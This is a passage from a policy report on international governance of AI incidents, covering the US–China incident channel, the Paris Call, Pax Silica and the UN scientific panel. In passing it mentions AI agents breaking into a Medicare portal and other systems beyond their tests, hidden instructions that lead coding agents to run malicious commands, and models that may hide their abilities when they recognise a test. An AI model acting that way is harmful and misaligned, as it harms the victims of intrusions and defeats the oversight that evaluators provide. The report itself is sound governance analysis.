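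- **Sam Altman**, OpenAI's chief executive, called for accurate and rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents. He also wanted secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share new vulnerabilities and threats.
- **Dario Amodei** of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents significant to global security.
- **Clément Delangue**, the head of Hugging Face, suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

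The proposals differ on how much to report and to whom. Under Amodei's threshold, the Medicare breach would probably have gone unreported. Delangue's proposal would give outsiders the best evidence, but also the most sensitive. Altman's channels would serve people who defend systems, though OpenAI had used only a public mailbox two weeks earlier. In Xinhua's account, no speaker names a body to receive the reports or a penalty for failing to send one.

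OpenAI has also created a voluntary reporting system. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, promises regular disclosures, and OpenAI released six reports with it. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but it set no timetable for complex cases. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack would have counted as complex, a category intended particularly for cases involving third parties. The framework therefore has no target for the cases a foreign government most needs to know about, only for those that mostly concern OpenAI.

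#### The OECD's work

The OECD has gone furthest towards a common vocabulary. Besides its definition, it published a framework in 2025 for what a report should contain, and it runs a public monitor of AI incidents. *AI Cybersecurity Tools Pose Imminent Global Risk, Prompting Regulatory and Insurance Shifts* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in that monitor, stated on 1 July that no major AI-driven cyber incident had yet occurred. The agent had entered the Medicare portal 13 days earlier, but even OpenAI did not know at that point. Whether or not that breach counts as major, a monitor that relies on public information cannot record what developers have not found or disclosed.

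The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) proposes building on the OECD's work and linking it to "red lines" (agreed limits on what AI may do). Incident reports would give governments the evidence they need to set and enforce those limits.

#### Lessons from other industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries. It discusses reporting near misses and whether a regulator or a body without enforcement powers should run the system. A near miss in AI might be an agent that tried and failed to enter a hospital's network. The hospital would still want to know, because a later attempt might succeed.

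*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) borrows from American rules on aviation, nuclear power and risky biological research. Developers would define what counts as an incident, promptly notify a government agency when one occurs, and then improve their defences. The agency would have to record the report and help contain the incident. Because the regime is national, a foreign victim would depend on the agency to pass on the warning.

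### What nuclear accident notification offers

States have addressed a similar problem before. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, Swedish instruments detected the radiation before the Soviet Union announced the accident. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which entered into force that October.

The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for another state's safety. The state where the accident happened must notify the states that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency. It must give the time, location and nature of the accident, then add details as they become available. Each party must name an authority and a contact point for sending and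 receiving these notices.

Under an equivalent rule for AI, OpenAI would have told the US government of the Medicare breach in August, and US officials would have called a known contact in the Australian government. Australia could then have taken the portal offline a month earlier. States would have to notify first and fill in details later, which would also remove OpenAI's reason for waiting. The duty would cover internal tests as well as released products, because it depends on possible harm to another country.

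The comparison has weak points:

- Governments license reactors and expect to hear when one fails. The United States would first have to require AI developers to report to it.
- Neighbours can measure radiation. An intrusion may leave traces that nobody notices, so a dishonest state or company has a better chance of keeping it secret.
- Nuclear accidents that affect other countries are rare. OpenAI alone had to inform more than 100 organisations in 2026, and a system that treated each case as a Chernobyl would soon be ignored.
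- The nuclear convention does not fine a state that stays silent. It relies on the state's interest in its reputation.

Contact points are still worth having despite these problems, because they cost little and need no agreement on liability. Australia may be a willing partner. The *Terms of Reference* for the review of the breach, issued by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), mention the country's work towards common global standards for reporting AI safety incidents.

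### Whether reports would help attackers

If a report of a flaw in a government website leaks before the flaw is fixed, criminals can use it. An international collection of such reports would be an attractive target, and some governments would hesitate to describe their weaknesses to a body that includes their rivals.

The security industry already deals with this for ordinary flaws by warning the software's maker privately and publishing later. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* lets the company publish under certain conditions, for example with the maker's permission, when attackers are already exploiting the flaw or when the maker doesn't respond. Incident reports could follow the same principle:

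| Recipient | Timing | Content |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | At once | Everything needed to find and repair the flaw |
| The victim's government, through a known contact | At once | Who was affected, when, and whether the intrusion continues |
| The shared international system | Soon afterwards | Type of incident, without technical details |
| The public | After the repair, or after a fixed period | What happened and why |

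The Medicare case supports separating public disclosure from notice to the affected organisation. OpenAI left the Medicare breach out of its first six reports, published on 16 September. That was defensible, because Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before and was still investigating. But the flaw did not justify waiting four weeks to tell Services Australia about the breach.

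The fixed period matters because victims may also prefer silence. Services Australia's head of information security wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without "mutual agreement". That condition is understandable during an investigation, but an indefinite veto would leave operators of similar systems unaware that they should check them.

Full agent traces need the most care because they can contain the steps of the break-in. Developers could remove those steps before publication and show the complete record only to the victim and to investigators bound by confidentiality. If a hospital has old equipment that cannot be repaired, the technical details might have to stay private for years, but the hospital's staff and national government would need them immediately.

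## The US–China incident channel, the Paris Call and Pax Silica

Between September and November 2026, three small groups of governments reached agreements on advanced AI, none of which is a treaty. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about incidents. A French-led group of states and companies signed the Paris Call, and ten members of the US-led Pax Silica initiative signed a declaration on protecting technology. Diplomats call such arrangements minilateral because a few states choose one another instead of negotiating with everyone at the UN.

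### How the United States and China resumed talks

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI returned to the leaders' agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026), the two sides agreed to establish shared guardrails for advanced models. But The Next Web found that neither government had said publicly what the guardrails would cover, and that the visit had produced no schedule, working group or signed text on AI.

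A few days later Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue. Both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The business news site Yicai reported that in late July the Chinese foreign ministry was still talking in general terms about carrying out the leaders' consensus.

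The United States and China agreed on the channel in September, when Xi visited Washington after a summer of break-ins by American companies' AI agents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on it in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House set out the result in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), released late on the last night of the summit. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (Korea Times, 2026) quotes the three relevant sentences, which set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, promise another exchange "by November 2026", and provide for "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI.

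The Chinese text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same, except that it keeps the term AI and puts the next exchange "in" November. The matching texts are some evidence that both governments wanted the channel, since each often publishes its own version of a summit. Over the name, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

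Trump immediately limited expectations. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he put the American lead at a year or more and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

Bessent described the channel more fully in a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. Each country would use it to notify the other of serious incidents linked to its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, which cites the official text of the speech. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the two countries also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. More than six weeks after the summit, Bessent was still describing the channel as something the governments were setting up.

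### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump arrived in Shenzhen on 18 November for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders and met Xi the next day. No joint text on AI accompanied the accounts that the participants gave afterwards:

- **Xi** called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper.
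- **Trump** told NBC that both leaders thought at least minimal limits would be a good thing. When NBC asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, as 張 (2026) reports in *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI*.
- **Trump** told reporters in Washington the following day that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).
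- **Bessent** said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", in a CNBC interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Bessent's point is the most specific, and it goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But Xi's published remark refers only to human control in general. Bessent's version would still let an officer order a cyberattack and leave every later step to a model, because a human would have been involved at the start. It also wouldn't cover a company's test that goes wrong, because that isn't a military operation.

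None of these four accounts describes progress on the incident channel. Foreign Minister Wang Yi did not mention it either when he listed the meeting's results that evening, in the opening statement published by the Hong Kong news site HK01. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, so the details may come later. The Korea Times had taken the promised "next exchange" to mean the Shenzhen meeting. If that is right, the two governments held the exchange they had promised but postponed the definitions.

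### What would happen after an alert

#### What counts as an incident

The September texts do not define an incident. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Bessent's later description adds two conditions, that the incident is serious and that it involves the reporting country's own models. Three cases show how much this leaves open:

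1. An American developer's agent breaks into a Chinese power company during a test. This fits Bessent's description best, but somebody still has to decide whether an intrusion that damaged nothing is serious.
2. A criminal gang runs a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 against an American hospital. The model is Chinese, but Beijing may know nothing about the attack and so have nothing to report.
3. Chinese intelligence officers misuse an American model to spy on American companies. The model's developer might tell Washington, which would hardly use a friendly warning line to pass the news to Beijing.

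A loose definition can save time in an emergency, when officials with a detailed list may lose hours arguing over whether an event is on it. But they need to agree at least on the minimum that calls for a warning, because a government that expects one may read silence as proof that an attack was deliberate.

#### Who picks up the phone

Neither government's September text names an office to run the channel. Bessent led the American preparations, perhaps because he also handles economic talks with Beijing. The officials United Daily News lists as sitting with the two presidents in Shenzhen came mainly from diplomacy, finance, trade and the leaders' own staffs. None of those listed represented a cybersecurity agency or an institute that tests models.

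That is normal for a summit, but a warning about an intrusion has to reach someone who can disconnect a machine. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach waited a day in a public mailbox. A message from one finance ministry to another could be delayed in the same way over a weekend.

#### What the other side must do

Journalists have compared the channel with the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a teleprinter link set up in 1963. The agreement behind it specified the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and made each government responsible for getting messages promptly to its leader. The link was working about ten weeks after the signing. The agreement did not define an emergency, so the US–China channel could also work without a definition, but it would need equipment, staff and a procedure.

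Suppose the agent in the first case has just entered the Chinese power company. The American developer first has to notice the intrusion, which took OpenAI almost eight weeks in the Medicare case. It then has to tell the US government, although no comprehensive federal law on AI requires this. American officials have to judge the incident serious and call Beijing, and Chinese officials have to believe them. The Chinese would probably ask for the agent's records to check the story, but Trump has said he does not want to open up American AI to China. The channel helps only with the call, and the two countries have yet to develop the rules and habits that the other steps depend on.

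In *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two sides should get into the habit of talking before the first crisis. Regular test messages and a joint exercise would take few resources and show each side who answers on the other side.

The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, CBS News reported. Officials could plausibly use either channel to discuss an AI agent's intrusion into a military network, so they would need to know in advance which one to use.

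### What third countries lose by being absent

Almost all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so only those two governments can readily require most of them to test their models, report accidents and hand over records. The two countries are also nuclear-armed rivals, and either might mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate. A conflict between them would harm other countries too, so those countries benefit from a working channel between the two even if they never use it.

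Other countries don't get the warnings, however. If an American agent breaks into a Kenyan hospital, the September agreement gives the United States no reason to notify anyone. The channel would not have helped Australia in the Medicare case either, although Australia is a close American ally. If a single flaw affects software in every country, the United States could warn China but not Kenya.

Third countries also have no say in what the "joint guardrails" will contain. These could include a limit on publishing the weights of models with strong cyber skills. Such a limit could slow criminals, and Washington has reasons to want it, but it would also cut off the supply of open-weight models that countries without their own developers might fall back on in another American shutdown. Neither government has announced such a plan, but they have no obligation to consult the countries that would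 lose most from it.

### The Paris Call of 9 November

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, most of them by video, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The meeting followed up on talks between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). It ended with a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which remains open to new signatories.

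#### Who signed and who only attended

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names six states and ten companies. *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen* (dpa-AFX) confirms the six states and lists the other leaders who joined the meeting.

| | States and organisations | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
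| Attended, but not among the signatories | Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom, the United States, the UN, the OECD | |
| Named as not having signed | China | Google, Meta |

LawZero, the AI safety organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, is among the research groups that support the call.

The developers of Astra and Mythos, the two American model families with the strongest published cyber results, have signed the Paris Call, but the US government has not joined. Meta, Google and Zhipu (Z.ai) signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 but are not on the Paris list. Judging by these names, the call covers fewer of the important developers than Seoul did, although the French presidency presented it as the first to unite companies behind a coordinated international response.

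Britain and Japan took part without signing. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute and promised to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, emphasised technical exchanges and thought states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Her comment may help explain why Japan did not sign, but she did not give it as a reason.

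dpa-AFX asked whether France was bypassing the EU, because the list of participants included no official EU representative. Three of the six signatory states are EU members, and the European Commission can already fine frontier developers under the AI Act.

#### The three commitments

The first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Evaluators would look particularly at malicious use, including cyberattacks, and at loss of control. The signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, ABC Color reports.

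This could help countries that did not sign. A Kenyan ministry could look up how well a new model attacks networks without having to ask the developer. It would still not learn which software the model had broken into, because the signatories would withhold that kind of result.

The signatories' second commitment is to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and cases where developers lose control of a model. They will also study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan to open secure channels for employees to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Such channels might have shortened the delay in the Medicare case if somebody at OpenAI had thought the company was waiting too long.

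Under the third commitment, each participant accepts responsibilities that match its role. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, strengthen internal oversight, and have a way to shut the models down. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

A shutdown mechanism cannot reach downloaded copies, and Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs have both published weights. The promise on liability could matter more to a foreign hospital, which under clear rules would know whom to sue and where. But the promise covers only large-scale harm, so an intrusion like the one in Australia would probably fall below the threshold.

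#### Whether the call lacks teeth

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the call lacks enforcement power, and also points out that the signatories set no shared risk limits. According to Libnanews, the French communiqué gives no timetable and no penalties. These omissions are hard to reconcile with the declaration's preamble, which refers to the urgency of "tangible and immediate results".

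The criticism is fair because, without a shared limit, two developers can run the same evaluation, publish the same score and still disagree about whether to release the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened earlier voluntary commitments, so a new promise with no penalty deserves some scepticism.

The Paris Call sets no date by which its repository must open. Until it does, OpenAI and Anthropic have stricter duties under the EU's Code of Practice, which sets deadlines for reporting incidents, than under the call. A date would strengthen the arguments that the call's defenders could make, which are that a modest text with both companies on it is more useful than a strict one without them, and that published promises give outsiders something to measure companies against.

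### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and advanced manufacturing. India became the tenth signatory in February 2026, according to News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026). The same ten states (Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States) signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November.

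The declaration identifies two things that the signatories will protect together. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, summarises them:

- **Sensitive technologies** are goods, software, materials, knowledge and components that AI supply chains need, where theft or illicit transfer would give "hostile actors" a significant military, intelligence or economic advantage.
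- **Critical infrastructure** includes ports, transport and communications networks, and the energy and computer systems that run them.

China's foreign ministry objected the next day to "exclusive groupings" in AI, although the declaration does not name China.

#### Access to models

The text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), recognises in its preamble the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but this aim gives no member a right to use a particular model. The signatories' more concrete language favours restricting access, by enforcing each country's rules against "undue access" to sensitive technologies.

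Membership has not so far protected the partners from American restrictions, so they have little reason to expect the declaration to guarantee their supply of American AI. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the others had all joined by June 2026, when the US export directive cut off their access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On the day of the November signing, the Commerce Department released its rule on advanced chips, which requires licences for many shipments to Singapore and the UAE, both signatories. Five days later Trump announced penalties for American companies that try to build data centres abroad, KJZZ reported.

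#### Misuse

The definition of sensitive technologies includes software, so it could cover a frontier model's weights. If it does, the ten states have agreed to cooperate against theft of the weights by a hostile state, which is one route to misuse. That would be useful because a state that stole Mythos 5 could run it without Anthropic's safeguards or monitoring.

The declaration is poorly suited to misuse that involves no theft or illicit transfer, such as when a criminal signs up for a public model or a developer has careless safeguards. According to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, Israel's government emphasised preventing leaks of sensitive know-how and reducing dependence on outside suppliers. It did not mention a duty to test models or report accidents. The United States and India had also used India's accession to criticise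 "fear-based" regulation, so Pax Silica is unlikely to produce strict rules for developers.

Of Pax Silica's five proposed working groups, the one on security and resilience is the most likely to address cyberattacks. Members discussed what the groups could deliver over the following six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report by the UAE's state news agency, WAM. The Emirati delegate also talked to the president of CrowdStrike, an American security company, about protecting models from end to end. Members could, for example, agree to warn one another when someone steals a model or when a model finds a flaw in port software they all use. By November, they had only proposed the groups.

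### The network of AI security institutes

The Paris signatories want to build their evaluation framework partly on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as founding members.

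The new name omits "safety", which the Trump administration had already removed from the name of the American institute, now CAISI. The United States chaired the network at first, and Britain later took over as coordinator. American participation is valuable because CAISI works with the leading developers, several of which let it test models before release.

Members have run joint exercises on testing models in different languages and on testing agents. An exercise in July 2025 included cybersecurity tasks and was meant to compare testing methods. This matters because two institutes can get different scores from the same model if one allows it more attempts or better tools. A shared method would let Kenya rely on a British result without repeating the test.

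The network is the only arrangement in this section to which Kenya belongs. China was not a founding member, so the network's methods may not match those that Chinese developers use. The network has no power to delay a release or order a developer to submit a model. Members may share testing methods without sharing models, and an institute with few staff and little computing power may learn how to run a test but be unable to run it.

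### Speed and secrecy in practice

Supporters of small groups argue that such groups can act faster than the UN's Global Mechanism, where any state can block a decision, and that they can share secrets. Warning all 193 UN member states about an unpatched flaw in hospital software would be dangerous, because some of them would exploit it.

The record on speed is mixed:

| Arrangement | Started | Furthest point by late November 2026 | Still to settle |
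|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | May 2026 | Agreement in principle in September | Definition, staff and procedure |
| Paris Call | June 2026, at the G7 | Signed declaration | Timetable, shared limits and incident mechanism |
| Pax Silica | December 2025 | Second declaration | What the five working groups will do |

All three groups produced a political text within a year, which is quick by diplomatic standards. The cybercrime convention took far longer to negotiate and still needs 37 more ratifications to enter into force. Once it does, it will oblige its members to act, whereas none of the three new texts requires developers to test models or governments to issue warnings. It is too early to know whether the small groups will cooperate as quickly as they agreed to. The US–China channel was only two months old at the end of November.

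Trust seems to affect secrecy more than group size does. The US–China channel has only two members, and they share very little. On the day Bessent praised the Shenzhen agreement, he also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said they were being used in cyberattacks. Pax Silica's members trust one another more, but Washington still gave its partners no exemption from the June directive.

The strongest evidence for small groups comes from the British and American institutes' joint test of Kimi K3. The institutes published their assessment a week after the model's release, before anyone could download the weights. They could do so because the task was narrow, their tools were already built and their staff were used to working together. They also made the main results public, so a health ministry in Nairobi that had no part in the test could use them to decide how urgently to patch its hospitals'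 computers.

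## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The United Nations has set up two bodies on AI for all its 193 members, most of which do not belong to any of the small groups that formed in autumn 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence, and governments discuss it once a year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can make binding rules, order model tests or demand a developer's records.

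### How the UN created the two bodies

World leaders agreed to create both bodies in September 2024, in a UN text called the Global Digital Compact. Diplomats negotiated the details in New York from January 2025, and the UN General Assembly adopted them by consensus that August in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
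|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts with three-year terms | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society |
| Work | Reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects | Discusses cooperation for up to two days a year |
| Result | An annual report, plus briefs on single topics | The co-chairs' summary |
| Limits | No policy prescriptions, no military AI | No binding rules, no military AI |

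The Secretary-General proposes the panel's members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026) reports more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists the panel's first 40 members, who come from 37 countries. Eight are from African countries, though none is from Kenya. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. Only four of the 40 people describing AI's risks are American or Chinese, although American and Chinese companies build almost all frontier models.

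### What the military exclusion leaves out

The limit to non-military AI became explicit in the June 2025 draft described in Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. This restriction probably made the bodies easier for military powers to accept. The UN General Assembly's separate resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* covers military AI and excludes civilian uses.

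The distinction between civilian and military uses of AI is hard to apply to hacking. The panel may assess whether a criminal could use a frontier model to shut down a hospital, but not what an army's cyber unit could do to the same hospital with the same model. The resolution does not define "military purposes", so it is unclear whether the panel may study an intelligence agency's use of AI. The panel's assessments may therefore omit some of the best-funded potential attackers. States can discuss those attackers in the Global Mechanism on ICT security, but would have to do so without the panel's help.

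### The panel's preliminary report

The panel presented its first report in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The members broadly agree with the findings, but no member has to endorse every point. The report is not an official UN position.

#### Cyber risk

The success rate of leading models on the CyberGym benchmark rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year. Each of its 1,507 tasks requires an AI agent to reproduce a known vulnerability in real software. The panel also warns that AI agents are targets. By hiding instructions in documents or code that widely used coding agents read, attackers got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. A hospital that installs an agent to defend its network therefore also gives attackers a new target.

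The panel reviews existing research and runs no tests of its own, so much of its account of Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic and Mozilla. It reports a 1,000 per cent rise in Firefox's monthly security fixes, but the figures it cites, 20–30 a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, show a rise of at least 1,300 per cent. This error is harmless, but governments without their own testers have few ways to catch a more serious one.

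The panel concludes that decisions about who may use such a model and how its users should disclose the flaws they find are becoming "matters of international policy rather than purely technical concerns". It does not propose who should make these decisions, because its mandate forbids it to prescribe policy.

#### Independent testing

Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders test to a common standard. Several technical problems would remain even if developers shared everything:

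| Problem | What it could do to a hacking test | Response the panel describes |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw the answers during training | It repeats a known exploit, so its score says little about new flaws | Keep the test questions private |
| The test is too easy | Two models of different ability get the same score | Build harder tests in realistic, changing environments |
| The model recognises that it is in a test | It may hide what it can do | Examine the model's internal workings, which requires deeper access |

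The panel writes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". That was already slightly too strong for Britain and the United States, whose institutes test some models before release. Since August it has also been too strong for the European Union, where the European Commission can now demand access to a model. It still holds for most other governments. According to the United Nations report, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model at all.

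#### Fragmented rules

The panel finds that some countries' AI laws contradict one another, and that governments have no common standard for comparing their test results. Governments and developers already meet at summits, in standards bodies and in the network of AI security institutes, but the panel calls these venues "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It describes a permanent UN platform as one promising way to complement them. For cyber risk, the lack of comparable test results seems the most urgent of these problems, because governments could share results without first agreeing on a law.

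An annual report would be slow for a field where models improve within months, so the panel can also publish short briefs. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a September brief on AI agents that covered the Hugging Face attack about two months after it happened. No government had to approve the brief, which probably sped up its publication.

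### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. Estonia's Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired the meeting with Egriselda López of El Salvador, wanted it to spark "AI's San Francisco moment", IT-Online reported. He was presumably alluding to the 1945 conference where states founded the UN.

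The result was much more modest. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a short account from the UN's digital technology office, lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI could do a great deal for development, but countries need the capacity to use it as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can build, govern and benefit from AI.
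- Developers and governments must protect human rights, especially those of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to cooperate because every country belongs to it.

None of the four mentions cyberattacks or frontier model testing, although one session was about safe and secure AI. The co-chairs wrote the summary themselves, so it does not commit any government to anything.

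Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) identifies a "Dialogue of Dialogues" as the meeting's main proposal. The UN would link existing initiatives, help countries make their technical standards compatible and develop shared minimum safety standards. If AISI and Japan's institute tested the same model, for example, a ministry outside their network could learn from the UN how the results compare. Chatham House accepts that this cannot counter American and Chinese dominance, but thinks it could strengthen other countries' collective position.

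Before the Geneva meeting, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, had already described it as a "dialogue of dialogues", according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Officials said then that they wanted to complement other initiatives, not centralise AI governance. The Geneva meeting confirmed this approach but did not settle which initiatives to link or who would do the work.

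*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) described the meeting as a rare opportunity at a time when other forums for international cooperation are shrinking. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for money and measurable progress in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

#### Plans for 2027

The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs are the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because the UN General Assembly has asked them to consult governments and "agree on common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. A single government could weaken those understandings considerably by refusing to agree.

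The common understandings will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. At that review, governments may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue and on what terms. Both bodies depend partly on voluntary donations, including to pay for travel by participants from developing countries.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

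France held the Security Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a ministerial meeting on frontier AI, which its foreign minister chaired. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the members and presented their proposals on incident reporting.

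The Council can discuss military AI and adopt decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. Neither the Center nor Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports any resolution or other formal decision from the meeting.

### Who takes part in making the rules

In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, took part in none. The scientific panel's report gives the same number in the present tense and credits it to the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD. The number is better read as a historical figure, because delegations from 163 countries have since attended the Geneva Dialogue.

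Attendance is a weak measure of influence, however. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) examines how far countries can shape the rules. It uses "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have been economically marginalised and whose people others have treated as racial minorities. In their account, the EU AI Act and the OECD's AI principles are spreading to countries that mostly had no part in writing them. Other governments copy EU rules because companies already follow them to sell in Europe, an influence known as the "Brussels effect". Critics worry that such rules may not suit the economies or enforcement agencies of the countries that adopt them.

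These countries are also writing their own rules and plans. By July 2025, 13 African countries, including Kenya, had published AI strategies or draft policies. The African Union's strategy groups the risks of AI into environmental damage, system failures such as bias, wider social effects such as unemployment, and threats to African values. As Okolo and Raji summarise it, none of these four groups is about AI that can hack.

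Governments that struggle to provide electricity, internet access and training may reasonably want to discuss those first, as the Geneva summary suggests many did. A forum that represents them fairly may therefore spend less time on dangerous cyber capabilities than a small group of states with frontier developers or testing institutes would, which complicates the case for inclusion.

### The American and Chinese positions

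Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that talks between countries about AI must not "drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. The United States still accepts some cooperation, and agreed that same week to set up an incident channel with China, but it prefers arrangements in which it chooses its partners. It has also opposed detailed discussion of AI in the UN's cybersecurity talks. A UN agreement on frontier models would do little without the United States, where most of them are built.

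China presents itself as the defender of developing countries' interests. The chair's statement from China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) called for urgent action on the uneven distribution of resources and the "unfair distribution of power" in AI. In July 2025, China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, through which Xi wants to work with developing countries.

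The organisation's membership, budget and powers remain unclear, so it is too early to count it as a working alternative to the UN. It could attract governments if it offers training, computing power or models, which the Dialogue does not. But a government that joined for these benefits might find it hard to press China for stricter safeguards on open-weight models.

### The argument for inclusion, step by step

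The practical case for bringing more states into rule-making has four steps:

1. States that suffer the attacks have information that the rule-makers need.
2. The rules will work only if those states help to carry them out.
3. States are less likely to respect rules that others made for them.
4. States that producer states leave out will turn to rival suppliers.

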